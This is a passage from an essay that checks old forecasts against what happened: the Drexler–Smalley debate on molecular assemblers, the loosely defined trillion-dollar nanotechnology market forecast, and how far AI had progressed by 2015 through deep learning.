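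Chemists had also made small molecules that behave like machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. It took about half a day to make each bond, whereas a ribosome makes around twenty a second. It also stripped the track as it went, so each machine could make only one product. It resembled an assembler in that it built a molecule in a set sequence, but the chemist fixed that sequence when building the track and could not change it afterwards.

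In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone, a nanotechnology researcher at MIT, said that researchers were working at a scale of a few tens of nanometres. He also said that DNA, their main building material, was very expensive even in small amounts.

### From 2015 to 2026

Protein design has advanced the most since then. Programs trained on known proteins can now propose sequences that are likely to fold into a chosen shape, although researchers still have to make and test many candidates. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that it had designed protein axles and rings that fit together into rotors. The parts turn back and forth at random because nothing drives them. In 2025 the group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multistep reaction.

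Drexler proposed the protein design route in 1981, and the gap he hoped it would close is now much smaller. But chemists still have no protein machine that can build whatever they specify.

DNA devices have also become faster. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long and swung it between positions in milliseconds with electric fields. It could move a molecule, but only with an accuracy of nanometres. Drexler does not expect such soft devices to place small molecules exactly. He told GiveWell about a design for a printer made of biological molecules that would work in water. Its resolution would be about a nanometre, because heat would shake it too much to do better.

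Progress with microscopes has been slower. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Jacob (2024) concluded that Drexler's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though the machines would be less impressive than he suggested. Jacob also found that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments. Although Jacob is an enthusiast, the first goal was to repeat an experiment in which a probe, working at 78 degrees above absolute zero, removed silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. Oyabu had done much the same about twenty years earlier, in 2003.

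In 2025 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported reversing the usual arrangement by standing specially made molecules on a silicon surface and lowering the microscope's tip to them. One kind of molecule repeatedly pulled hydrogen atoms off the tip. This is very close to a step that an assembler would need, but a manufacturing system would need a whole set of such reactions, including reliable ways to add carbon. Nobody has yet built the arm and adder needed to win the Feynman Grand Prize.

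### Smalley's fingers

In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley answered "never" to the question of when anyone would see Drexler's robots. The programmer Hal Finney, who typed out long excerpts for a mailing list in August 2001, said they contained nothing new for anyone who knew Smalley's criticisms. A scientist Pescovitz interviewed in 1997 had already used the phrases that made the article famous, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

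Smalley reasoned that because a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, a robot adding one atom in the right place would have to control every neighbouring atom as well, with a separate arm for each. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit in the reaction region, which is about a nanometre across (fat fingers). The atom being moved would also tend to stick to the arm carrying it, so the robot often couldn't release it at the right spot (sticky fingers).

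Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. He argued that an assembler would position a reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay attached to one another as they do in any reaction. He added that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed the letter in *Chemical & Engineering News* with three others.

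Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that the enzymes he knew of need water, and that a machine that works in water can't make anything that water attacks. He doubted that such a machine could make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly dry organic solvents. But those enzymes still did an enzyme's usual work, so the exception did not help Drexler much.

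Drexler then described a factory without enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a vacuum, at the right angle, and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He expected this to allow millions of reactions a second with the reliability of a computer's switches.

Smalley made his best argument in his final letter, where he wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way for the right bonds to form. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably under mechanical control.

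The sticking problem looks less serious when quantified. If the workpiece holds an atom more strongly than the tool does by an energy *E*, and the atom has time to settle, the chance that it stays on the tool is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *kT* is the typical energy of heat, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error rate of one in 10¹² requires *E* to be about 0.7 electronvolts, a fifth of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. A chemist therefore has to choose tools that hold the atom less tightly than the product does, which limits the possible designs but does not rule them out. This is consistent with the experimental evidence, since Oyabu's probe did put its silicon atoms back.

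Physicists who doubted Drexler for other reasons were not persuaded by Smalley. In interviews and writings that GiveWell collected, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the chemistry, and the Sheffield physicist Richard Jones wrote that the exchange had not delivered the "killer blow" that sceptics wanted. But more than twenty years later, nobody has refuted the claim about the short list of reactions, because nobody has demonstrated a long list.

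Both men also had something at stake. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanoscale research, and Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of dangerous robots threatened public support for it. Drexler wanted a programme to build what Smalley called impossible. In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's remark that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, while one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler's own forecasts did turn out to be too early.

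### Heat, friction and surfaces

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a 2004 post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones wrote that Drexler's *Nanosystems* contained no obvious errors and broke no physical laws. Living cells prove that molecular machines can exist. But he thought Drexler had borrowed too much from ordinary mechanical engineering, which may not work at the molecular scale, and had not worked out the details of many vital parts.

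Heat is the easiest of these problems to calculate. It makes the tip of an arm with stiffness *s* stray from its intended position by about √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, which is small enough for it to target a single atom. An arm a hundred times softer, as one made of protein might be, strays by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms. Drexler wanted to build with diamond for this reason, because it is much stiffer than protein.

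Jones agreed that a stiff enough arm could hold its tip steady to within an atom's width. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he pointed out that the arm's mountings would wobble too, along with every gear and bearing in the machine. Nobody had simulated a complicated mechanism in which all the supports were free to move. He raised several other problems:

- Surfaces. Very small machine parts are nearly all surface, and atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves. Experiments had found that some tiny diamond crystals cover themselves in graphite.
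- Friction. Where researchers could compare Drexler's estimates of sliding friction with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Friction turns into heat, which makes the surfaces less stable.
- The motor. Drexler's electric motor depends on electrons jumping across tiny gaps, so its parts have to keep very exact distances while they shake.
- Sealing. The machinery needs an extremely good vacuum, yet it has to take in raw materials and let out products. Even a few molecules of water or oxygen could damage it.

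Supporters had answers to some of these objections. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online forum post, pointed to adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond with hydrogen atoms on its surface, which melts at 270°C and recrystallises without turning into graphite. The commenter also noted that microscopes routinely position things with atomic precision at room temperature, despite the vibration. These are good replies to the claims that diamond parts can't exist or that heat makes precision impossible. But Jones was asking whether thousands of such parts would work together, which can't be settled by the stability of a single molecule or the precision of a large microscope on a heavy table.

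He phrased his challenges as research questions that somebody could start on immediately. When an interviewer later asked how much progress there had been, he answered "Not a great deal" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*). New simulation software had helped with heat, friction and surfaces until about 2008, when that work seemed to stop. He knew of no progress on the motor or the seal.

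### The reviews of 2006 and 2015

Two neutral organisations examined whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Congress had asked one of them, the National Research Council, only about molecular self-assembly. The council's committee held a workshop with experts in February 2005 and concluded that self-assembly was clearly feasible for materials and simple devices. It also chose to consider molecular manufacturing.

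The committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them because too few experiments had been done to show whether the key ideas worked. It thought nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would waste. It also noted that a model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it.

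The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and with studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after that paper, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison was a fair way for the committee to say it didn't know whether Drexler's ideas would be realized.

The National Academies report addressed timing only by extending the trend in the size of chip parts, which would bring industry to the scale of atoms in the mid-2040s. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Supporters took this as encouragement, as the title of Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* shows. Drexler, who was not a neutral witness, later told GiveWell that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington had been hostile to the idea.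 He said there was pressure first to prevent the study and then to reach a negative verdict, and that the recommendation disappeared from the executive summary.

GiveWell published its review in June 2015 as part of the Open Philanthropy Project, which was looking for causes to fund and wanted to know how dangerous the technology might be. The short study was based mainly on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone. Its author, Nick Beckstead, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He did not try to settle the technical arguments himself.

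Most of the five thought that some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about when:

- Drexler thought it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of the start of a well-funded and well-organised programme.
- Phoenix thought a secret government project might also take as little as ten years.
- Marblestone thought it extremely unlikely that the technology would cause dangers such as an arms race within the next ten years. He was right.
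- Moriarty guessed that, on an optimistic view, a microscope might build small solid objects atom by atom in about 30 years, with no way to scale the process up. He thought anything more advanced extremely unlikely before then.

None of the five people who gave estimates claimed that anyone was close to building an assembler. The two shortest estimates came from the two who had spent their careers promoting the technology, and both depended on a programme that did not exist. Moriarty, whose job involved moving atoms, gave the longest.

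### Was molecular manufacturing shut out?

Drexler believed that the field had stalled because policy was against it. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) describes his fear that US policy had rejected nanotechnology's original goals. According to The New Atlantis (2004), members of Congress who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential had molecular manufacturing in mind, rather than products such as stain-free trousers. If so, they funded something other than what they intended.

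The money went to other kinds of nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's notes record Marblestone's impression that the early vision of molecular manufacturing had inspired the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but that alarm about tiny robots pushed the initiative towards safer projects. It mainly paid for small, separate advances in chemistry and materials, such as new kinds of nanoparticle. Scientists avoided molecular manufacturing because being associated with speculation and doom could harm their careers.

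Two of the groups that promoted molecular manufacturing had far less money than the Initiative, which received more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 budget. GiveWell lists their 2013 revenue as $814,135 for the Foresight Institute and $2,194 for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Jones estimated that £10 million a year for ten years would be enough for real progress, though not for a nanofactory. That annual sum was about 1% of what the United States was spending on nanotechnology each year.

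Research on assemblers was not necessarily blocked. The National Nanotechnology Initiative did not award grants itself. As the National Research Council explains, it coordinated agencies that each chose their own projects, so a determined scientist could have applied to several. Its planners also had molecular machines in mind. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation told the Council that he expected products based on molecular nanosystems around 2015, with research on designing molecular machines to support them.

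Jones, who sat on funding panels in Britain and America, denied that there was a conspiracy in a comment on his own Soft Machines post. He wrote that very few scientists had applied for money to work on molecular manufacturing, because very few thought it had any chance of working. He said he would turn down a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would give the applicants $2 million for preliminary studies and ask them to come back in two years.

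One of Jones's readers concluded that supporters should wait until someone had won the Grand Prize before asking him for anything. That attitude can't have helped. Jones was a sceptic, but a group that expected success within ten or fifteen years should have found the terms he offered attractive.

Some projects did get money. In 1997 James Von Ehr, who co-founded the Grand Prize, started a company called Zyvex to build an assembler. In 2008 a group led by Zyvex won almost $10 million from the Pentagon's research agency and the state of Texas to develop atomically precise manufacturing with microscope tips. That year a British research council also gave Moriarty about £1.7 million over five years, partly to test whether a microscope could build diamond the way Freitas and Merkle had proposed. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by mechanical force alone, but did not build any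 diamond.

These grants were small compared with the billions spent on nanoscale technology, and nobody should have expected them to produce a nanofactory. But they were large enough to show that the first steps were not easy. A better-funded effort would have faced the same difficulties, though presumably with more people working on them.

### Much harder, with little to sell on the way

Even the technology's supporters disagreed about how to begin. Freitas and Merkle wanted to build diamond directly with microscope tips. Drexler preferred to start with proteins and DNA in water, then use those soft machines to make harder ones until the system could work without water. In Soft Machines, Jones objected that Drexler's plan requires a switch between incompatible environments and incompatible styles of design, and he couldn't see how anyone would do it. But he told GiveWell that he could not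 rule it out on technical grounds.

Either way, a long series of machines would have to come before the first useful nanofactory, and somebody would have to pay for each of them. A government can fund such a series, as it did for the moon landings. Otherwise, each stage has to earn enough to cover its cost. Jones pointed out that if diamond machinery worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures, it would have almost no economic value. A slow microscope that could build a speck of diamond would be a major scientific achievement, but a manufacturer would have little use for it.

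When intermediate products found customers, work shifted toward what those customers wanted. Zyvex came to sell microscopic grippers and carbon nanotube additives, which brought in revenue but were not parts of an assembler. Removing hydrogen from silicon was useful to people trying to build quantum computers, so they improved methods for placing phosphorus in silicon and had no reason to work on diamond. Protein design could help to make medicines, and it advanced quickly. Baker's designs are probably the nearest thing to the first stage of Drexler's plan, but most of the money for them came from people who wanted drugs and vaccines.

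If assemblers were impossible, we would expect researchers to find a necessary step that fails however the machine is designed. So far they have found single steps that work. This is evidence against Smalley's broadest claim, but we can infer little from a handful of reactions about how thousands of parts would work together in a nanofactory. A machine limited to a short list of reactions might also count as an assembler yet fall well short of what Drexler described.

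Progress in moving atoms with microscopes was slow even for well-equipped groups that had their own reasons to do it, and whose work would have helped to build an assembler. This counts against the funding explanation, which implies that progress should have been fast wherever money was available. Jones told GiveWell that people had invested in IBM's early work on moving atoms, then cut back when the hoped-for advances did not arrive. In that case, the difficulty at least partly caused the lack of money. The rapid rise of protein design is better evidence for Drexler, because it suggests that a sustained, well-funded effort could have brought the soft route forward by some years. It is not strong evidence that such an effort would have finished by 2015, since the recent progress relies on machine-learning methods that hardly existed in 2000.

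A more decisive test would be to build a small solid object, perhaps a few hundred strongly bonded atoms, by mechanical placement alone, and count the errors. If the error rate kept falling as the tools improved, Smalley's objection would be much weaker, and the cost of each improvement would show what more funding might have achieved. If the rate stopped falling well above one in a million, whatever the researchers tried, Smalley would look much closer to right. By Moriarty's optimistic guess, the first such objects would appear in about 2044.

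## Did nanotechnology become a trillion-dollar industry by 2015?

The most widely quoted official forecast of the period was that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. By the broadest count, it reached that figure, perhaps two years early. A narrower estimate, made in 2010, put the 2015 market at $26 billion. Both figures cover only nanoscale technology, because molecular manufacturing did not exist. They differ mainly because the broad count includes the full price of any product with a nanoscale part.

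### Where the trillion came from

The National Science Foundation held a workshop on the social effects of nanotechnology in September 2000. Two of its officials, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, edited the report, *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2001), which forecast a world market of more than $1 trillion a year in 10 to 15 years. Five sectors made up nearly all of it:

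- materials and manufacturing processes: $340 billion
- semiconductors: $300 billion
- pharmaceuticals: $180 billion, about half of the industry's output
- catalysts for oil refining and chemicals: $100 billion
- aerospace: $70 billion

These figures add up to $990 billion, but they measure different things. The catalyst figure is a projection of an existing market, worth about $30 billion in 1999 and usually growing 10% a year. At that rate it would reach $100 billion in about 2012 without any new invention. The pharmaceutical figure is the price of all the drugs that would depend on nanotechnology in some way.

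Roco (2004) explained in *The US National Nanotechnology Initiative after 3 years (2001–2003)* that the estimates came from direct contacts with experts in large American, Japanese and European companies. These experts knew their markets, but their companies had research programmes in the field, so they were likely to think it important.

Roco also had a stake in the forecast, having proposed the Initiative at the White House in March 1999 and later chaired the committee that coordinated it. By his account, the forecast surprised people until 2001, but by 2003 industry and governments were using it as a reference for investment decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts federal spending on the programme at about $20.9 billion between the 2001 and 2015 financial years. The trillion-dollar figure was useful to anyone seeking funding,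 though nobody can say how much of that spending it helped to secure.

The wording of the forecast also changed as people repeated it. Roco (2001), *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, said that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion of products. Roco (2003), *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, described them as products in which nanotechnology "will play a key role". At other times he has counted products that need nanotechnology to be competitive, or products that incorporate it. A drug purified through a nanoscale filter is affected by nanotechnology but contains none, while nanoparticles in a car's paint hardly play a key role in the car, even though it incorporates nanotechnology. Each wording therefore gives a different total, but most people who quoted the forecast shortened it to "the nanotechnology market".

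### Two million workers

The workshop report also forecast that the industry would need about 2 million workers. Cientifica, a consultancy that sold reports on nanotechnology, later gave the Foundation's figure as 200 million. That must be a mistake, because $1 trillion of output from 200 million workers would be only $5,000 per worker.

Roco estimated that the industry would need 2 million workers by dividing $1 trillion by the $500,000 he assumed each worker would produce a year. He then split the workers between regions according to where one manufacturer had sold its scanning probe microscopes. The United States had bought 40–45% of them, so he assigned it 0.8 to 0.9 million workers. To reach a total of 7 million jobs, he borrowed a ratio from information technology, where each worker was thought to create another 2.5 jobs in related fields.

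The worker forecast was therefore the sales forecast in another unit. The same seems to be true of the figures that later appeared to confirm it. Roco (2012), in *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, a set of slides, lists these world totals:

| Year | Status in the slides | Market | Workers | Market per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Actual" | About $30 billion | About 60,000 | $500,000 |
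| 2010 | "Actual" | About $300 billion | About 600,000 | $500,000 |
| 2015 | Estimated in 2000 | About $1,000 billion | About 2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 2020 | Extrapolated | About $3,000 billion | About 6,000,000 | $500,000 |

The last column is not in the slides but is calculated from the other two. Output per worker is unlikely to have stayed at exactly $500,000 for ten years while the industry grew tenfold, so someone probably calculated the "actual" workforce from sales instead of counting people. If so, the growth in the workforce figures is not independent evidence that the forecast was on track.

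### One car in three markets

Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 cars a year at $25,000 each. Every car has a plastic moulding worth $50, which the maker has strengthened with a dollar's worth of nanoscale clay. (The prices are invented.) The value of this nanotechnology market depends on which price goes into the count:

| What is counted | Per car | For 200,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The car | $25,000 | $5 billion |
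| The moulding | $50 | $10 million |
| The clay | $1 | $200,000 |

*Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, an article by the editor of the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk, criticized the method used by Lux Research, a firm that sells market research on new technologies. It objected that this method counts the full value of every Chevrolet Impala as part of the nanotechnology market because one component contains nanoparticles.

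None of the three prices measures what nanotechnology added to the economy. Without the clay, the carmaker would have used a slightly heavier or weaker moulding and sold almost the same number of cars. The gain is the difference in value between the two mouldings, perhaps a few dollars a car. But for a new cancer drug that works only as a nanoparticle, the full price might be a fair measure. A useful count would have to distinguish the two cases, which a rule based on whether a product contains something nanoscale cannot do.

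Cientifica warned in its report that a drug costing $100 a dose might contain 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, and that it was counting the full $100. It also observed that, halfway to 2015, there was little sign of an industry based on nanotechnology. It still forecast a market of $1.5 trillion by 2015 without semiconductors and $2.95 trillion with them. The $1.45 trillion difference is more than four times the actual world sales of semiconductors in 2015, which were about $335 billion. Cientifica must have been counting the phones and computers that contain the chips, or else it expected the chip industry to grow enormously.

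Nanowerk gave pigment as another example of how arbitrary this can be. Pigment makers in the United States sold $2–3 billion of pigment a year, and no one called all paint, ink and plastics the pigment market. If all the pigment grains shrank to nanoscale, the analysts' method would produce a nanotechnology market worth many hundreds of billions of dollars, even though customers might be buying the same paint.

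### What the later counts found

Lux made the best-known count, which separated established nanotechnology from emerging nanotechnology. According to the National Research Council, Lux estimated that nanotechnology accounted for $158 billion of product sales in 2004, but that 92% of this came from established materials and processes and less than $13 billion from what it called emerging nanotechnology. Pharmaceutical Processing World (2004) reported Lux's forecast that sales of products incorporating emerging nanotechnology would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15% of world manufacturing output. Lux expected sales of the basic nanomaterials to be only $13 billion that year, equal to 0.5% of the $2.6 trillion. It also said that nanotechnology was not an industry or a sector, which people quoting the forecast seldom mentioned.

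BCC Research, another seller of market reports, instead added up sales of nanomaterials, tools and devices in its report *Nanotechnology: A Realistic Market Assessment*. A blog post, *What is Nanotechnology currently worth?* (2010), gives BCC's total as $11.67 billion for 2009, with a forecast of about $26 billion for 2015. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) breaks the 2015 forecast down into more than $19 billion for materials, $6.8 billion for tools such as microscopes, and $0.2 billion for devices. These forecasts don't show what companies actually sold in 2015.

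Even the narrow estimates differed. BCC estimated that nanomaterial sales were $9 billion in 2009, while Lux had forecast only $3.6 billion for 2010. The two firms presumably used different criteria to separate nanomaterials from ordinary chemicals.

In 2014 Lux published a count that put sales of nano-enabled products at about $730 billion in 2012 and about $1 trillion in 2013. On this evidence the Foundation's forecast came true early, although Lux's own forecast for 2014 looks much too high. The count was not entirely independent of the Foundation, which publicised it. *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, a notice in Lab Manager, mentioned that people had challenged the trillion-dollar estimate and offered journalists an interview about the count's importance with Roco, who had made the forecast.

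| Source | Its interest | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roco, 2000–2001 | Ran the programme that the forecast supported | Products that nanotechnology would affect | $1 trillion in 10–15 years |
| Lux, 2004 | Sold research to companies and investors | Full price of products with emerging nanotechnology | $2.6 trillion in 2014 (forecast) |
| Cientifica, about 2007 | Sold reports and advice | Full price of products | $1.5 or $2.95 trillion in 2015 (forecast) |
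| BCC, 2009–2010 | Sold market reports | Materials, tools and devices | $26 billion in 2015 (forecast) |
| Lux, 2014 | Sold research; the Foundation publicised the count | Full price of nano-enabled products | About $1 trillion in 2013 |

Roco drew a smooth curve from $30 billion in 2000, through about $250 billion in 2009, to $1 trillion in 2015, which is growth of roughly 25% a year. The points on the curve don't seem to come from one consistent count. The 2009 figure is in line with Lux's, which covered emerging nanotechnology. On that definition, Lux had found less than $13 billion in 2004, so the market can't have been $30 billion four years earlier.

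The $30 billion figure does not fit the Initiative's own broad definition either. The catalysts and disk heads already on sale by then would alone have at least doubled the baseline, making growth from it look slower.

The $3 trillion that Roco gives for 2020 continues the same curve, so it cannot help to settle the matter.

### Do computer chips count?

Much of the answer depends on whether chips count as nanotechnology, since they made up $300 billion of the original trillion-dollar forecast and are inside a large share of the other products it covered. Roco counted them. He cited $20 billion of nanotechnology revenue at Intel in 2003, about two thirds of the company's sales that year, and predicted that semiconductors using nanotechnology would bring in $300 billion in 2010, five years earlier than originally forecast. World sales of all semiconductors in 2010 were about $298 billion,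 so the prediction was right only if practically every chip sold counted as nanotechnology, including the many cheap ones that manufacturers still made with older, larger parts.

A writer in Semiconductor Digest argued that chips don't traditionally count as nanotechnology. The usual definition requires new properties that scaling down alone would not predict, and a transistor from the 32-nanometre generation works in much the same way as one with 500-nanometre parts. But the Initiative's own definition also covers properties that are much better but not new. Smaller transistors are faster and use less power, so an official could reasonably count chips as nanotechnology.

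If chips count as nanotechnology, a method that counts the full price of every product containing them has almost no upper limit. Roughly 90 million new cars and other light vehicles were sold worldwide in 2015, for a total of $1.8 trillion at an average price of $20,000. If a little more than half of them contained a chip with parts under 100 nanometres, these sales alone would have met the trillion-dollar forecast.

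### True, false or too vague?

The forecast as Roco first worded it was probably true, but it could hardly have been false. The chip industry already planned to shrink its chips below 100 nanometres, and chips go into nearly everything. Sales of products "affected by" nanotechnology could therefore reach a trillion dollars with or without a revolution in manufacturing.

As most people understood it, the forecast was false. Someone who read in 2001 that nanotechnology would be a trillion-dollar market would have imagined an industry on the scale of cars or oil, with companies selling nanotechnology to customers who wanted it. BCC's forecast for that kind of market is about one fortieth of a trillion dollars. Even if that figure were too low by a factor of five, the conclusion would be the same.

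The published forecast is therefore too loosely defined to count as a success or a failure, and anyone who cites it as either has chosen a definition first. To make it checkable, the workshop report would have had to settle several things in 2001:

- Which price to count, that of the finished product or that of the nanoscale part.
- Which products qualify. It could have excluded the kinds of catalyst, disk head and chip already on sale in 2000, or reported them separately.
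- Which year, and whether in current dollars. Because of inflation, $1 trillion in 2000 was equivalent to nearly $1.4 trillion in 2015.
- Who would do the counting, preferably a statistical agency with nothing to sell and no programme to defend.
- How likely the forecasters thought it was.

A forecast that met these conditions might have been a 70% chance that sales of new nanoscale materials and components, at their makers' prices, would exceed $50 billion in 2015. It could have failed, but it would have been much less useful for supporting a budget request.

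One of Roco's forecasts is easier to test. In his 2004 article he estimated that by 2015 control of materials at the nanoscale would be raising productivity by at least 1% a year, as information technology had in the 1990s. American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the decade to 2005, but by only about half that in the next decade. Nanotechnology could have contributed a full percentage point only if everything else together had contributed about half a point, which is hard to believe.

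In the same article he thought it "conceivable" that early detection and treatment might end all cancer deaths by 2015. Cancer killed nearly nine million people that year, but this doesn't disprove his forecast, since he said only that such an outcome was conceivable.

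## What had AI achieved by 2015, and were the forecasters merely early?

By the end of 2015, computer programs could name the objects in photographs about as accurately as a trained person, transcribe phone calls with roughly one word in twelve wrong, and play many simple video games as well as a professional tester. But each program did only one narrow kind of task, far short of human-level AI. None could do a scientist's or an office worker's job, let alone redesign itself, as the Singularity Institute had expected its own AI to be doing by about 2008 or 2010. AI has advanced so far since 2015 that the forecasters could argue they were wrong only about the timing.

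### What AI could do in 2015

The clearest progress was in recognising images. In the yearly ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the object in a photograph belongs to, and it makes an error if all five are wrong. The figures below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an account of the contest, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which describes the winning entry of 2015.

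| Year | Winner's error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Features designed by people |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Features designed by people |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep neural networks |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Deep neural networks |

A person who tried the same task got 5.1% wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result to beat that figure, but warned that this does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar things, such as 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed, so the contest favoured a program that had the whole list of categories built in.

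Speech recognition had improved over a longer period. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) report that the share of words systems got wrong in recorded phone calls between strangers fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% with their own system. They put the human error rate at about 4%. Their system still got 14.1% of words wrong on a harder set of calls.

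They also extrapolated from the trend and thought machines could match people on this task within a decade. Two years later, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon and a larger team reported an error rate of 5.5% for IBM's system, still short of the human performance they measured. Extending a trend worked well here because the trend tracked the thing being forecast, whereas the price of computing is only one of the things human-level AI depends on.

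IBM's Watson was better known to the public. PBS (2011) recalled that sceptics had played down Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov because chess is essentially a set of complex maths problems, so a quiz in ordinary English looked like a fairer test. In February 2011 Watson won $77,147 on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, against $24,000 and $21,600 for two of the show's greatest champions, although it answered "Toronto" to a clue about Chicago's airports in the category "US Cities". IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* explains that the machine used 90 servers to run hundreds of algorithms on each clue, and pressed the buzzer only if enough of them agreed on an answer. More than two dozen people had spent five years building it.

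The most general system of the time came from Google DeepMind. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested one learning program on 49 Atari games, giving it only the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible moves. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional tester's score is 100%, the program reached at least 75% on 29 games. It did badly at games that require long plans, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers called such games a major challenge for every existing program.

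In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called DeepMind's game-playing system the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that learned *Breakout* could not play *Pong*.

Even the less ambitious forecasts were ahead of what AI had achieved by 2015. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil predicted that by the second decade of the century computers would read on their own, understanding and modelling what they read. By 2011 Watson had processed Wikipedia, encyclopedias and novels, but it used them only to find and score short answers and could not have discussed any of the novels.

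### The route that worked

All of these systems except Watson relied on deep neural networks. These networks pass numbers through layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, weighting some more than others, and sends on the result. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After millions of examples, the network can do the task without anyone having written instructions for how to do it.

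The turning point was the ImageNet contest of 2012. A team from the University of Toronto used graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many small calculations at once, to train a deep network with 60 million adjustable numbers. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. A year later, the vast majority of entrants used deep networks.

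Adding layers should let a network represent more complicated patterns, but beyond a certain depth, ordinary networks got worse even on the images they had trained on. The 2015 winners solved this by adding shortcuts that carry each block of layers' input around the block, so the block only has to learn a correction. With the shortcuts, a 34-layer network did better than an 18-layer one, and the winning entry included 152-layer networks.

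Data mattered as well as design. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an earlier DeepMind paper, attributes the breakthroughs in vision and speech to training deep networks on very large datasets. Saon and colleagues trained their speech recognizer on nearly 2,000 hours of phone calls, and thought that matching human performance would most likely take several orders of magnitude more data.

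Researchers later applied the same approach to text. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, about 3,000 times as many as the Toronto network. Developers then trained these models further on people's ratings of their answers, and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The leading AI systems of 2026 came out of this work.

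Few of the forecasters had expected it. Yudkowsky thought that a small team would design a seed AI through its own insight into intelligence. Kurzweil mentioned training neural networks to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature, which is close to what happened. But he thought the "most compelling scenario" was to copy the brain. Researchers would cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection, or send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to scan the brain from inside. He expected such robots to be viable by 2030. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged that people found his claims about software more controversial than those about hardware.

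Brain scanning is nowhere near that stage. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. AI researchers did borrow loosely from neuroscience. Mnih and colleagues cite two ideas that did not require scanning a human brain. They trace their network's filters to 1960s research on the visual cortex, and compare its replaying of stored experience to a process in the hippocampus.

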